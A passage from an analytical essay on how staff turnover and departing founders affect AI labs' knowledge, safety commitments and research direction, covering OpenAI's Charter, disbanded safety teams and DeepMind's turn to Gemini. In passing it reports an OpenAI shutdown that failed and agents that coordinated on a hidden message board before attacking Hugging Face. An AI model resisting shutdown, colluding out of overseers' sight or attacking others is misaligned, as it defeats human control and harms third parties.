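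March also ran a version of the model in which the facts keep changing. An organisation without turnover then gets steadily worse, because everyone agrees on beliefs that are going out of date. Of all industries, AI is the most likely to resemble this version.

The model depends on the assumption that the organisation can tell who is right. This is reasonable for many things at a lab. If a newcomer proposes a better way to filter training data, the lab will find out whether it works when it trains its next model. But if she thinks that a safeguard nobody has ever needed is a waste of time, there may be no feedback until the day the lab needs it. Turnover should therefore improve a lab's knowledge of whatever it tests often, and do the most harm to its knowledge of rare events.

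Newcomers also bring what they learned elsewhere. In *Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles*, published in October 2026, Li, Zheng and colleagues tried to find out what that is worth. They used about 535 million employment records to map how people in AI jobs moved between stock-market-listed companies from 2010 to 2022, and ranked the companies by centrality. A company scores highly if it hires many people from other high-scoring companies.

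A rise of one standard deviation in a company's centrality went with a 2.3% higher value the following year, after allowing for the number of staff, assets and other differences. Companies that jumped sharply up the ranking were later worth about 10% more than similar companies that hadn't. One possible explanation is that experienced recruits bring know-how with them, which economists call learning by hiring. But earnings didn't clearly rise after such a jump, so another is that promising companies attract talented people and investors at the same time, as Li and colleagues acknowledge.

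They also found that the top positions in AI change hands often. In the United States, 72.6% of the companies in the most central tenth of the AI network were still there a year later, compared with 90.5% in the network of people moving from other kinds of jobs. These figures do not measure employee retention. The result fits the idea that an advantage in AI depends on people who can leave, but fashions in the job market would explain it equally well.

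The study covers few events relevant to frontier AI labs. OpenAI and Anthropic weren't listed companies, DeepMind counts as part of Alphabet, and the data stop at the end of 2022. The study is stronger evidence that companies benefit from hiring experienced people than that losing them does no harm.

### What carries over to AI labs

Benkard's result is the hardest to apply to AI labs, because Lockheed did everything it could to keep its methods the same. Industry executives told him that even improvements could set a plant back by disrupting workers' routines. AI labs change their methods constantly, and much of what their staff know goes out of date while they still work there.

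Benkard estimated that only about 70% of production tasks were common to Lockheed's original L-1011 and the shorter version it introduced in 1978. Suppose that 70% of a lab's know-how carries over from one generation of models to the next, and that there are two generations a year. After a year, only 49% of the original knowledge would still be useful even if nobody left. If 18% of the staff had left, about 40% would remain. Under these hypothetical but not unreasonable assumptions, new methods would make about half of the lab's original knowledge obsolete, while departures would remove less than a tenth.

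Fast growth also makes forgetting harder to notice. If a lab's volume of work doubled every year and its experience faded at Lockheed's rate, it would still have about 60% of the experience it would have if it forgot nothing, because most of that experience would be recent. The optimists are therefore probably right that a growing lab can lose people without much harm to its everyday skill at training and running models.

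The reasons behind safety rules stay relevant for longer, but everyday work doesn't renew people's knowledge of them. The lesson of OpenAI's failed shutdown, that an alarm is no use unless the off switch works, will apply to systems with different designs. A lab that forgets this lesson will relearn it only through another failure. Lockheed's plant was building planes the whole time, yet at the rate it forgot, 23% of what it knew would be left after three years.

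Mockus's finding that newcomers did no harm may not apply to labs, where growth produces most of the newcomers. If Aranda's explanation is correct, the finding depends on newcomers doing simple tasks, but Anthropic now hires few juniors, and labs don't recruit senior researchers for such work. The Chrome result is a closer match because it comes from a fast-growing software project with highly paid engineers and plenty of applicants. It suggests that turnover won't make a lab's ordinary software deteriorate.

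AI might also change what organisations forget. Li and colleagues note evidence that generative AI helps less experienced workers most, partly by spreading what their better colleagues know. An assistant that could search every design document and old discussion would make it much easier for a new employee to find out why a rule exists. But it could only find what somebody wrote down, and people are careful about what they write when a dispute might end up in court.

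All of these studies measure things that are easy to count, such as hours, defects or share prices. None of them examines whether an organisation kept its commitments after the people who made them had left, so any conclusion about safety commitments has to rest on the accident cases, which are few and have many causes.

A lab could do better with its own records by copying the phone factory study. Lab employees often wait for their shares to vest before resigning, much as the factory's workers waited for payday, and the vesting dates are known. The lab could compare the safety tests it ran in the two months before a large vesting date with those from the two months after, and count how many mistakes in each group came to light later. If the teams that had just lost people made more mistakes, turnover would be a likely cause. A single lab might have too few departures for a clear answer,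 but several could pool their results without revealing who had left.

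## What founding teams know and what is lost when they go

The people who wrote a lab's commitment may remember what had gone wrong beforehand, which alternatives they rejected, and what they agreed on but never wrote down. Suppose a lab requires two people to approve any test that gives a model internet access. An early employee remembers that a tired engineer once approved such a test alone over a weekend, that the team first considered banning these tests, and that everyone expected the second approver to come from a different team. A newcomer who knows only the written rule can satisfy it by asking a teammate for the second approval.

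Unwritten understandings are the easiest to lose, and people can disagree about what they were. A week after OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni wrote to its oversight bodies in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, saying that the company had encouraged them to draw on independent safety organisations and that they had followed the working norms of the time. OpenAI disputes their account of the dismissals, and neither side can point to a written version of the norms. None of the three was a founder, so they must have learned these norms from colleagues. Informal knowledge can outlast the people who started it if enough others keep acting on it.

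A lab can also lose track of a warning when nobody has left. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition that opposed OpenAI's restructuring, describes what happened before the company's agents attacked Hugging Face. In May, a team noticed that agents on separate tasks were exchanging messages on an improvised board, but nobody understood what it meant. In early July, staff accidentally wiped the board when they rebuilt a crashed server. The attack followed that month. Turnover probably explains little of a lapse that took only two months.

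### A promise to help a rival

The OpenAI Charter contains the best public example of a promise that needs explaining by the people who wrote it. OpenAI first published the Charter in April 2018, according to the programmer and blogger Willison (2026). It promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI before OpenAI did, OpenAI would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger might be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". OpenAI said it feared a race late in AGI's development that left no time for safety precautions.

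In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to stop competing with any value-aligned project that came close to building AGI first, and gave a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. If someone at OpenAI now decided that Anthropic had a 60% chance of building AGI in that time, she would still have to decide whether Anthropic counts as value-aligned and whether the promise applies if OpenAI's own chances are just as good. She would also have to decide whether "stop competing" means withdrawing products like ChatGPT, which didn't exist in 2018. The Charter doesn't settle these questions. The people who drafted it might know the answers, or they might know that they never agreed on any, in which case their successors could stop searching the wording for them.

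Even the meaning of "AGI" is unclear. The Charter defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. *Pathways to AGI* (Fletcher and Khan, 2026) describes leaked documents in which Microsoft and OpenAI tied AGI to $100 billion in profits. It also notes a suggestion by Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, that some models have already reached a kind of AGI. If she is right, the rival has already succeeded, but by the profit test, success could be years away. Someone who took part in the 2018 discussions could explain what sort of machine the group had in mind.

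OpenAI didn't say who wrote the Charter, but Dario Amodei evidently helped shape this clause. Tech Brew, summarising a New Yorker investigation that drew on more than 200 pages of his notes, reports that he argued for a "merge and assist" clause. He left in 2020 and now runs one of the companies most likely to benefit from it, so OpenAI could hardly treat him as a neutral interpreter. The published clause doesn't mention merging, perhaps because the drafters rejected that idea or because "merge and assist" was only a nickname.

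Joshua Achiam was also at OpenAI in 2018, and he later ran teams working on safety and on keeping the company to its mission. He left in July 2026 after almost nine years, according to Expansión's *La directora de ética de OpenAI se va en plena fuga* (2026). He said he had been considering it for some time and could see a way to work on AI safety from outside a frontier lab. OpenAI can still call him, but someone would first have to realise there is something to ask him, and he won't be in the meeting to correct a colleague who misreads the clause.

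The promise in OpenAI's Charter still exists on paper years after its best-known advocate left, because a legal agreement preserved it. Not For Private Gain points out that California and Delaware allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025 on conditions that included adopting the Charter as the principles for carrying out its mission.

OpenAI's leaders have been less clear. In April, Altman (2026) set out five principles in *Our principles* without mentioning the clause. He expected periods when OpenAI would need to work with governments and "other AGI efforts" to solve safety problems before going further, but that is much weaker than a promise to stop competing. Euronews (2026) noticed a related change of emphasis, from building AGI safely in 2018 to society learning to cope with each new level of capability in 2026. In September, Not For Private Gain asked OpenAI to say in its first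 annual report on its mission whether it was still committed to the clause, and to describe any preparations for carrying it out.

Altman co-founded the company, so he must have known about the clause. His new principles suggest a respectable reason for dropping it, since he wants to keep power from concentrating in a few companies and helping the front-runner might concentrate it further. But he also promised to be transparent about "when, how, and why" the principles change, and he didn't say whether this one had. An employee who joined last month can't tell from the two documents whether OpenAI has rejected the clause, overlooked it or kept it.

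### Founders still at the labs

Founders are the easiest early staff to count. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, a statement of 30 November 2026, carries the names of Altman and Greg Brockman. Seven former OpenAI leaders started Anthropic, according to KTVU's *Live updates* on the trial of Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI. *Wave of defections from former OpenAI CTO Mira Murati's $12 billion startup* (Kahn and Goldman, 2026) reports that Andrew Tulloch left Thinking Machines for Meta in late 2025, and that Barret Zoph and Luke Metz left to return to OpenAI in January. That summer, Weng became the fourth founder to leave.

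| Lab | Founders | Still there | Date and evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 11 | At least 2: Altman and Brockman | November 2026, statement by OpenAI |
| Anthropic | 7 | All 7: Dario and Daniela Amodei, Tom Brown, Jack Clark, Jared Kaplan, Sam McCandlish and Chris Olah | Early 2026, public roles; number of founders from KTVU |
| Google DeepMind | 3 | 2: Demis Hassabis and Shane Legg | Early 2026, public roles |
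| xAI | 12 | 1: Musk | Spring 2026, press reports |
| Thinking Machines | 6 | At most 2: Murati and Schulman | July 2026, Axios and Kahn and Goldman |

The xAI entry is the least certain because it relies on press reports that all 11 of Musk's co-founders had left. If those reports are right, xAI lost well over half of its remaining founders each year on average, and so did Thinking Machines.

OpenAI's losses look dramatic but are fairly ordinary. If its 11 founders had left at the company's general rate of 18% a year since 2015, only about one would remain, and at least two do. Anthropic is the real exception. At its general exit rate of 11%, seven people would have only about a 2% chance of all staying for five years. (Founders own far more of the company than other employees and also run it, so nobody should expect them to leave at the same rate.)

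Brockman has used his long service to play down other exits. "I'm a constant, Sam is a constant", he said in August, according to Mint's *OpenAI leadership exits*, adding that the company had gone through different eras with different leaders. Two founders can preserve a lot of history, but OpenAI's remaining founders can explain one side of the dispute over Altman's 2023 dismissal much better than the other. Brockman resigned in protest when the board dismissed Altman, and Sutskever, the co-founder who helped to bring about the dismissal, has left.

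Founder counts also miss some of the people who matter most. Dario Amodei joined OpenAI after it began, so the table would not have counted him even if he had stayed. Sources also differ on who is a founder. Fletcher and Khan call Ben Mann a co-founder of Anthropic, although the usual list of seven leaves him out. A better way to find out who remembers a promise is to look for the people who argued over its wording.

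Simo wrote *Joining OpenAI at 10* four months after arriving to run the company's applications business. She said that safety had always been part of OpenAI's "DNA" and praised the company for making it everyone's job instead of leaving it to a separate team of gatekeepers. She didn't mention the Charter, the 2023 dismissal, or the separate safety teams that OpenAI had created and dissolved. The post marked the company's tenth birthday, so she may have known all this and sensibly left it out. But a new employee who relied on such accounts wouldn't learn what else OpenAI had tried. Simo moved to a part-time advisory role for health reasons in July 2026, Expansión reported, less than a year after she joined.

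### What Anthropic's founders took from OpenAI

Anthropic's founding shows that technical knowledge can move without disappearing from the place it came from. In January 2020, ten researchers published *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, a paper from OpenAI about how models improve as they grow. Four of them (Kaplan, McCandlish, Brown and Dario Amodei) were later among Anthropic's founders. They had found that a model's loss L, a measure of how badly it predicts the next piece of text, falls smoothly with its number of parameters N, the adjustable values inside it. Given enough data and training,

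L(N) = (K / N)^0.076

where K is a constant. A model with ten times as many parameters therefore has a loss about 16% lower. This was commercially valuable because a lab could fit the curve to cheap, small models and estimate how well a very expensive one would do before paying for it.

The formula was public, and some of its authors, including Alec Radford and Jeff Wu, stayed at OpenAI. Anthropic's founders also took with them know-how that was harder to publish. Brown was the first author of the paper on GPT-3, then the largest language model OpenAI had built. He and his colleagues had seen what goes wrong when training at that scale, so they could start again without repeating every mistake.

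OpenAI evidently kept enough of that know-how to release ChatGPT in 2022 and GPT-4 in 2023, and it led the industry for a while after losing the group. If the exits harmed its ability to train models, the harm was too small for outsiders to see.

Anthropic's founders probably learned something about governance too. They had watched OpenAI add a profit-making arm in 2019 and take a large investment from Microsoft. They set up Anthropic as a public benefit corporation, a company whose directors may weigh a public purpose against profit. In 2023 they described a trust whose members hold no shares in the company and would eventually choose most of its directors. They may have been trying to avoid OpenAI's problems, though they had other models to learn from. In 2025 OpenAI also became a public benefit corporation, controlled by its non-profit.

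When Dario and Daniela Amodei left OpenAI, the company lost influence that was harder to reproduce than a training method. Dario had been vice-president of research and Daniela vice-president of safety and policy (Nolan, 2025, *New 'OpenAI Files' report sheds light on deep leadership concerns*). Because Dario had overseen GPT-3, colleagues couldn't easily dismiss his calls for caution by saying he didn't understand the technology. A new head of safety might hold the same opinions but have much less influence.

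Even so, it's hard to know whether OpenAI would be safer if the group had stayed. The same people did much to show that bigger models perform better, and they might have pushed OpenAI to scale up faster.

### When a company drops its founders' model

The most relevant research on founders' lasting influence comes from the Stanford Project on Emerging Companies, which followed nearly 200 young technology firms in Silicon Valley from the mid-1990s. Its researchers asked how each founder had originally thought the company should treat its employees, and how the company's leaders viewed the question later. *Labor Pains*, a 2001 paper by James Baron, Michael Hannan and Diane Burton, used the project's data.

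The researchers classified the answers by how each company meant to keep people (through affection for the company, interesting work or money), how it chose recruits, and how it controlled their work. Most companies came close to one of five models. In a "commitment" company, for example, people stay because they feel they belong, managers hire for fit with the culture, and colleagues hold each other to shared standards. A "star" company hires the most talented people it can find, gives them challenging work and trusts them to manage it themselves.

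Baron and colleagues found that turnover rose when leaders changed a company's employment model. The extra departures were concentrated among the longest-serving employees, a pattern they called "old guard disenchantment", and higher turnover was associated with worse performance. An earlier paper from the project found that companies whose founders had favored the commitment model later employed fewer managers and administrators than those whose founders had favored a bureaucratic one. Founders' early choices therefore seem to have lasting effects on a company.

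OpenAI fits this pattern quite well. French-Owen noticed that its longtime staff still thought of it as a laboratory after it had become a product company. Baron and colleagues would predict that such people leave when the company changes.

The Stanford findings warrant caution. A company in trouble might change its model and lose staff for the same underlying reason, and statistical adjustments only partly correct for this. Most of the firms were also far smaller than today's labs, and none could offer employees anything like Anthropic's shares, which might keep disenchanted long-serving staff from leaving for years. The researchers measured turnover and business performance, so they couldn't show whether companies that kept their founders' model also kept their promises.

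### Founders' grudges and changes of mind

Founders' memories can also mislead them. Nolan, citing Karen Hao's book *Empire of AI*, reports that the Amodeis described Altman's tactics as "gaslighting" and "psychological abuse". They may have had good reason, but people who leave after such a quarrel could easily conclude that OpenAI's main problem was its leader and that a lab with better leaders would be fine. Coxon and Wu, who had worked at both companies, thought the race itself was the problem. A newcomer with no history with Altman might see that more easily.

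Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI shows that founders can disagree so badly about what they promised that a court has to settle it. Musk accused the company of abandoning its non-profit purpose. OpenAI's lawyers replied that nobody had ever promised it would remain a non-profit forever, and that Musk wanted to slow its growth and help xAI, according to KTVU. The jury sided with Altman.

Old documents can reveal more than the people who wrote them. ABC7 News' *Musk v. Altman live updates* reported that Musk's side produced a 2017 journal entry in which Brockman asked, "Financially, what will take me to $1B?" Brockman's stake in OpenAI is now worth nearly $30 billion. The entry doesn't prove that money decided anything at OpenAI, since people can want both to be rich and to help humanity. But a founder would probably leave out such a detail when telling new staff about the early days.

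Some of what founders remember is also out of date. Altman now calls the worry about releasing GPT-2 "misplaced". If he is right, a founder who still insisted on the same caution as in 2019 would be passing on a mistake. However, Brundage disputes OpenAI's account of that release.

The strongest evidence against relying on founders is that they change their minds. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI worried about a competitive race. In a November 2026 statement, Altman and Brockman welcomed commercial competition because it speeds up progress, leaves people with more options and makes it harder for power to end up in a few hands. They also called for shared safety standards and limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people, so they still worry about safety. But they now see benefits in competition that the Charter didn't mention, and forgetting probably doesn't explain the change.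 Anthropic has also revised its safety commitments with its founders still in charge.

Retaining founders doesn't guarantee that a lab will keep its promises. A founder who stays can explain why the lab made a promise and what has changed since, but only if someone asks and the founder is willing to answer honestly.

### Records that would show what a lab forgot

When a lab changes a promise, its staff may have forgotten why the promise was made, or they may remember the reason and disagree with it. The most useful record for telling which happened is whatever staff wrote when they made the change. If they stated the original reason and argued that it no longer applied, they had not forgotten it, even if their argument was wrong. If they complained that nobody knew why the promise existed, they had lost the context. If they wrote nothing, later employees will also have trouble telling why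 the promise changed.

Drafts with dated comments would show which alternatives the writers rejected. A list of exceptions to rules would help trace informal agreements. If managers had always waived a rule for small experiments, then suddenly stopped or began waiving it for large ones, someone may have misunderstood the original arrangement. Incident reports should mention similar past incidents. An investigator could check whether OpenAI's staff had linked the message board they saw in May to the agents' behavior in July before the attack made the connection obvious.

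Outsiders can recover some of this from public pages. Willison traced a clause under which Microsoft would lose its commercial rights to OpenAI's technology once AGI arrived. He followed the wording on OpenAI's website from 2019 until the clause apparently ended in April 2026. This method usually shows what a company promised and when the wording changed, but rarely why. For OpenAI's early years, some of the best evidence of people's reasons is in private notes like Amodei's and Brockman's, which the company may not have had in its own files.

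To find out why Altman's principles of April 2026 omit the clause on helping a rival, an investigator would want the 2018 drafts and any discussion that preceded the principles. If someone raised the clause and the group decided to leave it out, OpenAI changed its mind without saying so. If nobody raised it, the company had forgotten one of its most unusual promises while at least two of its founders were still there.

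## Whether departing leaders change what a lab works on

When a research leader resigns and the lab soon drops her project, her resignation may have caused the decision. The lab may also have lost interest in the project first, and she may have left because of that. Or a rival's success may have changed the lab's plans and also brought her a better job offer.

The order of events gives some clues to whether a leader's departure changed a lab's direction, followed a change already made, or coincided with a change that had another cause. Suppose a lab gives 10% of its computing power to robotics, and the head of robotics resigns in June. If her resignation changed the lab's direction, the share should stay near 10% until June and fall afterwards, perhaps when a successor with other interests takes over. If the lab had already lost interest, the share might have dropped to 4% the previous winter,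 and her resignation should make little further difference. If a rival's new coding model had alarmed the whole company in January, the share could fall before or after June, but other research teams would lose computing power too, including some whose leaders stayed.

The order in which events become public can make an exit look more important than it was. Executives often decide on a reorganisation months before they announce it, and senior people hear about it early. If the head of robotics learns in May that her budget will shrink in September and resigns in June, outsiders see an exit followed by a cut, though the decision to cut came first. An exit can also be both a result and a cause of a change in direction, since a lab that is slowly giving up on robotics may do so faster once the person who argued for it has gone.

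### OpenAI's disbanded safety teams

Since 2024 OpenAI has disbanded three teams that worked on the long-term risks or effects of advanced AI.

| Team | Leader leaves OpenAI | Team ends | Where its members went |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superalignment | May 2024 (Sutskever and Leike) | May 2024, within days | Other research teams |
| AGI Readiness | October 2024 (Brundage) | October 2024 | Economists to the new chief economist, the rest to various teams |
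| Mission Alignment | July 2026 (Achiam) | By February 2026 | All seven to other teams |

Superalignment, which looks from these dates like the best example of exits changing what a lab does, was reportedly short of computing power while Sutskever and Leike were still in charge. OpenAI set up the team in mid-2023 to find ways of controlling AI far more capable than people, and promised it a fifth of the company's computing power. A New Yorker investigation that Tech Brew summarised in April 2026 found that the team got only about 1% to 2%, a tenth or less of what it was promised, on the oldest hardware.

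OpenAI promised 20% of the computing power it had secured by July 2023, for use over four years, so the promised amount would become a smaller share of the total as the company bought more chips. But for growth alone to turn 20% into 2%, OpenAI's computing power would have had to increase tenfold in less than a year. The company could also have planned to deliver most of it later, though that is hard to reconcile with Leike's complaint that his team was struggling to get enough for its research.

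The shortage therefore came before the exits and helped to cause at least one of them. The exits may have changed whether the team survived. OpenAI moved the researchers to other teams and put Schulman in charge of alignment research, and he left for Anthropic in August. It could have appointed a new leader and kept the group together, as it did with Preparedness when Mądry changed jobs that July.

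The crisis of November 2023 could also explain both the shortage and the exits. Sutskever had helped to remove Altman, so he was in a poor position to demand more chips after Altman returned. But if the team was already short of computing power in September 2023, the crisis may have worsened the shortage but can't have started it.

Commercial pressure is another possible common cause. Fortune (2024) reported that OpenAI's staff had only nine days to test the safety of GPT-4o before its launch. The model came out on 13 May 2024, the day before Sutskever and Leike announced that they were leaving, so OpenAI was already rushing before they left. Fortune adds that Murati often had to settle arguments between safety researchers and the commercial team. Her exit that September may have mattered more than it seemed to at the time, because replacing the person who settles arguments can change the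 result of every later one, whereas losing an advocate removes only one person's arguments.

Altman told The New Yorker that his "vibes" didn't fit much of traditional AI safety work. The Decoder's *OpenAI's safety brain drain finally gets an explanation* treats this remark as his explanation for why so many safety researchers left. If that's right, his preferences shaped both what OpenAI funded and who wanted to stay. Altman, who has stayed at the company except for five days in November 2023, would then have done more to change its direction than any leader who left.

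The case of AGI Readiness is harder to judge because Brundage's resignation and the end of his team were announced together. The team had advised OpenAI on how well prepared the company and the world were for AGI. ITPro's *Another senior staffer just left OpenAI* describes the economic research group as part of the team "until recently", which suggests that OpenAI had begun to break up the team before the announcement. The economists moved under Ronnie Chatterji, the company's new chief economist, whose arrival may have mattered as much for them as Brundage's exit. OpenAI divided the other members among several teams, so it is difficult to trace what became of their work.

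The Mission Alignment team is the clearest case of the three. Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reported that OpenAI had moved its seven employees elsewhere and made its leader, Achiam, "chief futurist". He stayed for about five more months, so his resignation can't have ended the team. (Despite the name, OpenAI had created the team to promote the company's mission of making AGI benefit everyone. Its end tells us little about how much technical alignment research the company does.)

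### Google DeepMind's turn towards Gemini

At DeepMind, reporters have documented more of the steps, including several that came long before the best-known exits:

- April 2023: Google merges its AI labs Brain and DeepMind, about five months after OpenAI launched ChatGPT. Hassabis gets the Gemini project going that year and soon passes its management to his deputies.
- October 2024: Google moves the team behind the Gemini app into DeepMind, according to Android Authority's *Behind the scenes* (2024).
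- April 2025: the Financial Times reports that DeepMind has made it harder for staff to publish their research.
- Summer 2025: Google promotes Koray Kavukcuoglu, DeepMind's chief technology officer, to chief AI architect.
- Mid-2025 to mid-2026: DeepMind reassigns most of the authors of the AlphaFold2 paper.
- June 2026: Shazeer, who co-leads Gemini, leaves for OpenAI, and Jumper leaves for Anthropic.
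- 5 August 2026: Hassabis gives up the post of chief executive to become DeepMind's chairman and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. Kavukcuoglu takes over daily operations. The same day, news breaks that DeepMind's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, is leaving with Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le to start a company called Discovery Loop.

Google had clearly turned DeepMind towards Gemini before any of the exits in 2026. The change at the top was partly a formality. In *What Google’s AI Shake-Up Means for Pichai Succession*, Peers thought it didn't mean much because Kavukcuoglu was already running the lab day to day. Five people told Reuters that he had overseen model development for more than a year (*Google’s DeepMind shakeup reflects drive to make Gemini an AI leader*, The Indian Express). In Nolan's *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to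 the unraveling* (2026), an engineer said that Google had been slowly moving reporting lines away from Hassabis. Google denies that power has moved from London to California and says DeepMind will keep its research autonomy.

Some of the dates are uncertain. Reuters reports that Kavukcuoglu moved to California in 2025, while The Straits Times' *Google shifts AI power to California in race against Anthropic, OpenAI* gives 2026. A few months' difference doesn't matter here, because the turn towards Gemini began in 2023, but it would matter a good deal if a leader's exit and a lab's change of direction were close together.

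Some researchers probably left because of the new direction. One former engineer told Nolan that people who joined before 2023 thought they were joining a research lab and suddenly had to build products for Google. DeepMind also introduced a stricter internal review and held back some papers on generative AI for six months so that competitors couldn't benefit from them. These limits would have bothered the same people, and anyone who gave up a university job partly because DeepMind let them publish would have had less reason to stay.

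The AlphaFold exits support this explanation less than they seem to. DeepMind moved some of the authors to Gemini and others to enzyme design, genomics, nuclear fusion or Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. Those are new scientific projects, and some of the researchers may have welcomed them. Jumper then joined Anthropic, whose main business is language models, so a wish to avoid language models can't be the whole reason he left. Thirteen of the 29 authors have left since the paper came out in 2021, and some probably left before the reassignments began.

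The new direction explains the loss of Gemini's own leaders even less well. Cyprus Mail's *Google AI shake-up puts Greek Cypriot Hassabis in top science role* (2026) notes that Shazeer, Dean and Vinyals had led Gemini together, so Google was putting more resources into their project. A more plausible explanation is that Gemini's poor position may have led to both their exits and the reshuffle. By the summer of 2026 Gemini had fallen behind its rivals, especially in coding, and its new flagship version had missed several release dates. DeepMind staff told Nolan that people were leaving out of frustration at being behind and for the chance of shares in a rival that hadn't yet gone public. One engineer said that Google usually responds to a failing project with a huge reorganisation.

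Dean gave a different reason, telling The New York Times that outside a public company his team could make decisions that weren't purely in the company's financial interest. Nolan (2026), in *Demis Hassabis steps down from Google DeepMind CEO role*, reports that Alphabet is a founding investor in Discovery Loop and will provide computing power. Google has therefore kept a stake in the research Dean wants to do but no longer directs it. A Google spokesperson told Axios that Dean's exit and Hassabis's change of role were not connected (*Google's AI leadership shuffle*, 2026). Even if neither decision led to the other, the same frustrations could have contributed to both.

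### What DeepMind's new leadership could still change

DeepMind began changing direction under Hassabis and could go much further without him. Under him, it pursued a wider range of research than its rivals did, and he treated winning a Nobel Prize as a business goal, according to The Indian Express' *Google AI chief Demis Hassabis becomes Alphabet chief scientist in leadership shakeup*. People who worked with him said he had resisted some projects that might have earned Google more money, although his allies reject the idea that he neglected the business. Kavukcuoglu now controls Gemini, the products built on it and DeepMind's more speculative research, and he has the final say when they compete for chips.

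Reuters reported that senior leaders in Google's cloud division thought Kavukcuoglu's appointment would ease their disputes with DeepMind over Google's limited supply of AI chips. If the share of chips for scientific research was steady in the year before August 2026 and drops sharply afterward, that would be evidence that Hassabis had been protecting it.

The exits on 5 August may more directly affect a smaller group, the staff who reported to some of the departing leaders and had unusual freedom to do research unrelated to training Gemini. Google didn't immediately say what would happen to those teams or their projects. If most of the projects have ended by the summer of 2027 while similar ones under leaders who stayed are still going, it would be reasonable to conclude that the exits changed what DeepMind works on. If both kinds end at about the same rate, Google's general concentration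 on Gemini would be the better explanation.

Gemini's performance is a poor test of the new leadership. Google has released Gemini 4 since Hassabis stepped aside, but said it had begun training the model before then. Kavukcuoglu also ran model development long before his promotion, so a better or worse Gemini wouldn't show what the promotion changed.

Research that tracks only official appointments can also miss people who set a lab's direction. Google co-founder Sergey Brin no longer has an executive title, but in April 2026 he told hundreds of employees that DeepMind had to move faster. He has also used his position to steer resources towards AI that can improve itself.

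Hiring is an equally unreliable guide to what a lab works on. Zeki found that DeepMind was gaining ground in hiring for robotics and machine learning for science, even while management was concentrating on Gemini. Both can be true because managers can move people between projects. A biologist who joins to work on proteins counts as a scientific hire even if she spends her second year improving a chatbot.

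### When a leading scientist dies

Cause and effect are easier to separate when a leader dies, because the death is unlikely to result from a change in research priorities. *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?* (Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin, 2019) uses such deaths to study academic life scientists in the United States. It identifies 12,935 stars, about 5% of the relevant workforce, by measures such as funding, citations, patents and prizes. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still doing research, at an average age of 61.

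The next step was to define what each star had worked on. Azoulay and colleagues took the papers from the last five years of the star's life on which the star was the senior author. For each paper, an algorithm found other articles on similar subjects, whoever had written them, and they treated each such group of articles as a small subfield. This gave them 3,076 subfields that had lost a star. They compared these with 31,142 subfields of stars who were still alive, matching the original papers by journal, year, approximate number of authors and citations, and the stars by age. The effect of a death is then

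effect = (change in subfields that lost a star) − (change in matched subfields)

Comparing the two groups removes the effects of anything that influenced both, such as a general rise in research funding. The comparison is more convincing because the two groups had followed similar paths before the deaths.

After a star scientist died, former co-authors published less in the subfield and everyone else published more. In an earlier version of the paper, Azoulay and colleagues put the increase among people who had never worked with the star at 8.6% on average. Not counting the star's own papers, this was enough for the subfields as a whole to grow relative to matched subfields. Most of the new contributors came from other fields. They built on different earlier research, and their papers were especially likely to become highly cited.

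Azoulay and colleagues think outsiders stayed away because they were reluctant to challenge a famous scientist in her strongest field. The stars themselves don't seem to have kept outsiders out by controlling grants or journals, but fewer outsiders moved in when a star's close collaborators could still limit access to funding or publication.

This is good evidence that one person can hold a field on its course just by being there, and that the field may benefit when she is gone. A resignation is different, though, because people choose it. A researcher may resign because the lab has already changed direction, and that is the very problem the study avoids. (It doesn't avoid it perfectly. Only 41% of the deaths were sudden, and about half followed a long illness, during which colleagues could have begun to change their plans.)

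Leaders who resign can continue their work elsewhere or keep influence at the lab. After leaving OpenAI, Leike continued his alignment research at Anthropic, so his work benefited a competitor. Google will keep collaborating with Dean's new company on machine-learning systems. Hassabis is still DeepMind's chairman, so a researcher who was reluctant to challenge his ideas in July 2026 may have been just as reluctant in September.

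The cost of research makes an even bigger difference. After a professor dies, an outsider with a new idea can apply for a grant and start work. At an AI lab she would need many chips, and the executives who allocate them are usually the ones who stayed. She is more like an outsider in a subfield where the dead professor's allies still control the money. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their results to fields like particle physics, where a few large teams depend on very expensive equipment. Training frontier models is one of those fields, so their results give no reason to expect new ideas to grow by 8.6% when a lab loses its chief scientist.

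### Counting safety papers

A lab's publications might reveal a change of direction that its executives never announced. *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies* (Delaney, Guest and Williams, 2024) is a useful starting point. It identifies 80 papers on developing AI safely that Anthropic, DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024. Of these, 31 were about improving how models learn from human feedback, and 19 about working out what happens inside a model. Only one was about building deliberately misaligned models to study them, and none was about keeping control of a model that might be misaligned.

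These figures are out of date, and they stop two months after Sutskever and Leike left OpenAI. Papers take months to write, so many of those published that summer had probably been started before the two left. A newer count using the same method could compare the years before and after their departure.

Such a count would need to cover a long period. If the 80 papers were spread evenly over the three labs and 31 months, each lab would have published about five every six months. A lab with that average would publish two or fewer in about 11% of six-month periods by chance alone, so a fall from five to two in the six months after a leader leaves would be weak evidence that anything had changed.

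Changes in publication rules would be harder to account for. DeepMind's six-month delay would reduce the number of papers for a while even if its researchers did the same work. Moves between labs could also distort the counts, because Delaney and colleagues assigned papers to labs partly by the first author's employer. If an OpenAI researcher moved to Anthropic and finished a paper there, OpenAI's count could fall and Anthropic's could rise, although the research hadn't changed.

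Changes in a lab's research topics would show the effect of departures better than changes in its total research output. Delaney and colleagues pointed out that research on human feedback also makes models more useful to customers, so a lab has a commercial reason to continue it whoever leaves. Research on deliberately misaligned models has less commercial value and probably depends more on someone senior arguing for it. If the less profitable topics declined only after their advocates left, the departures would be a likely cause, but commercial pressure would be more likely if the decline had already started.

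### Data that could tell the explanations apart

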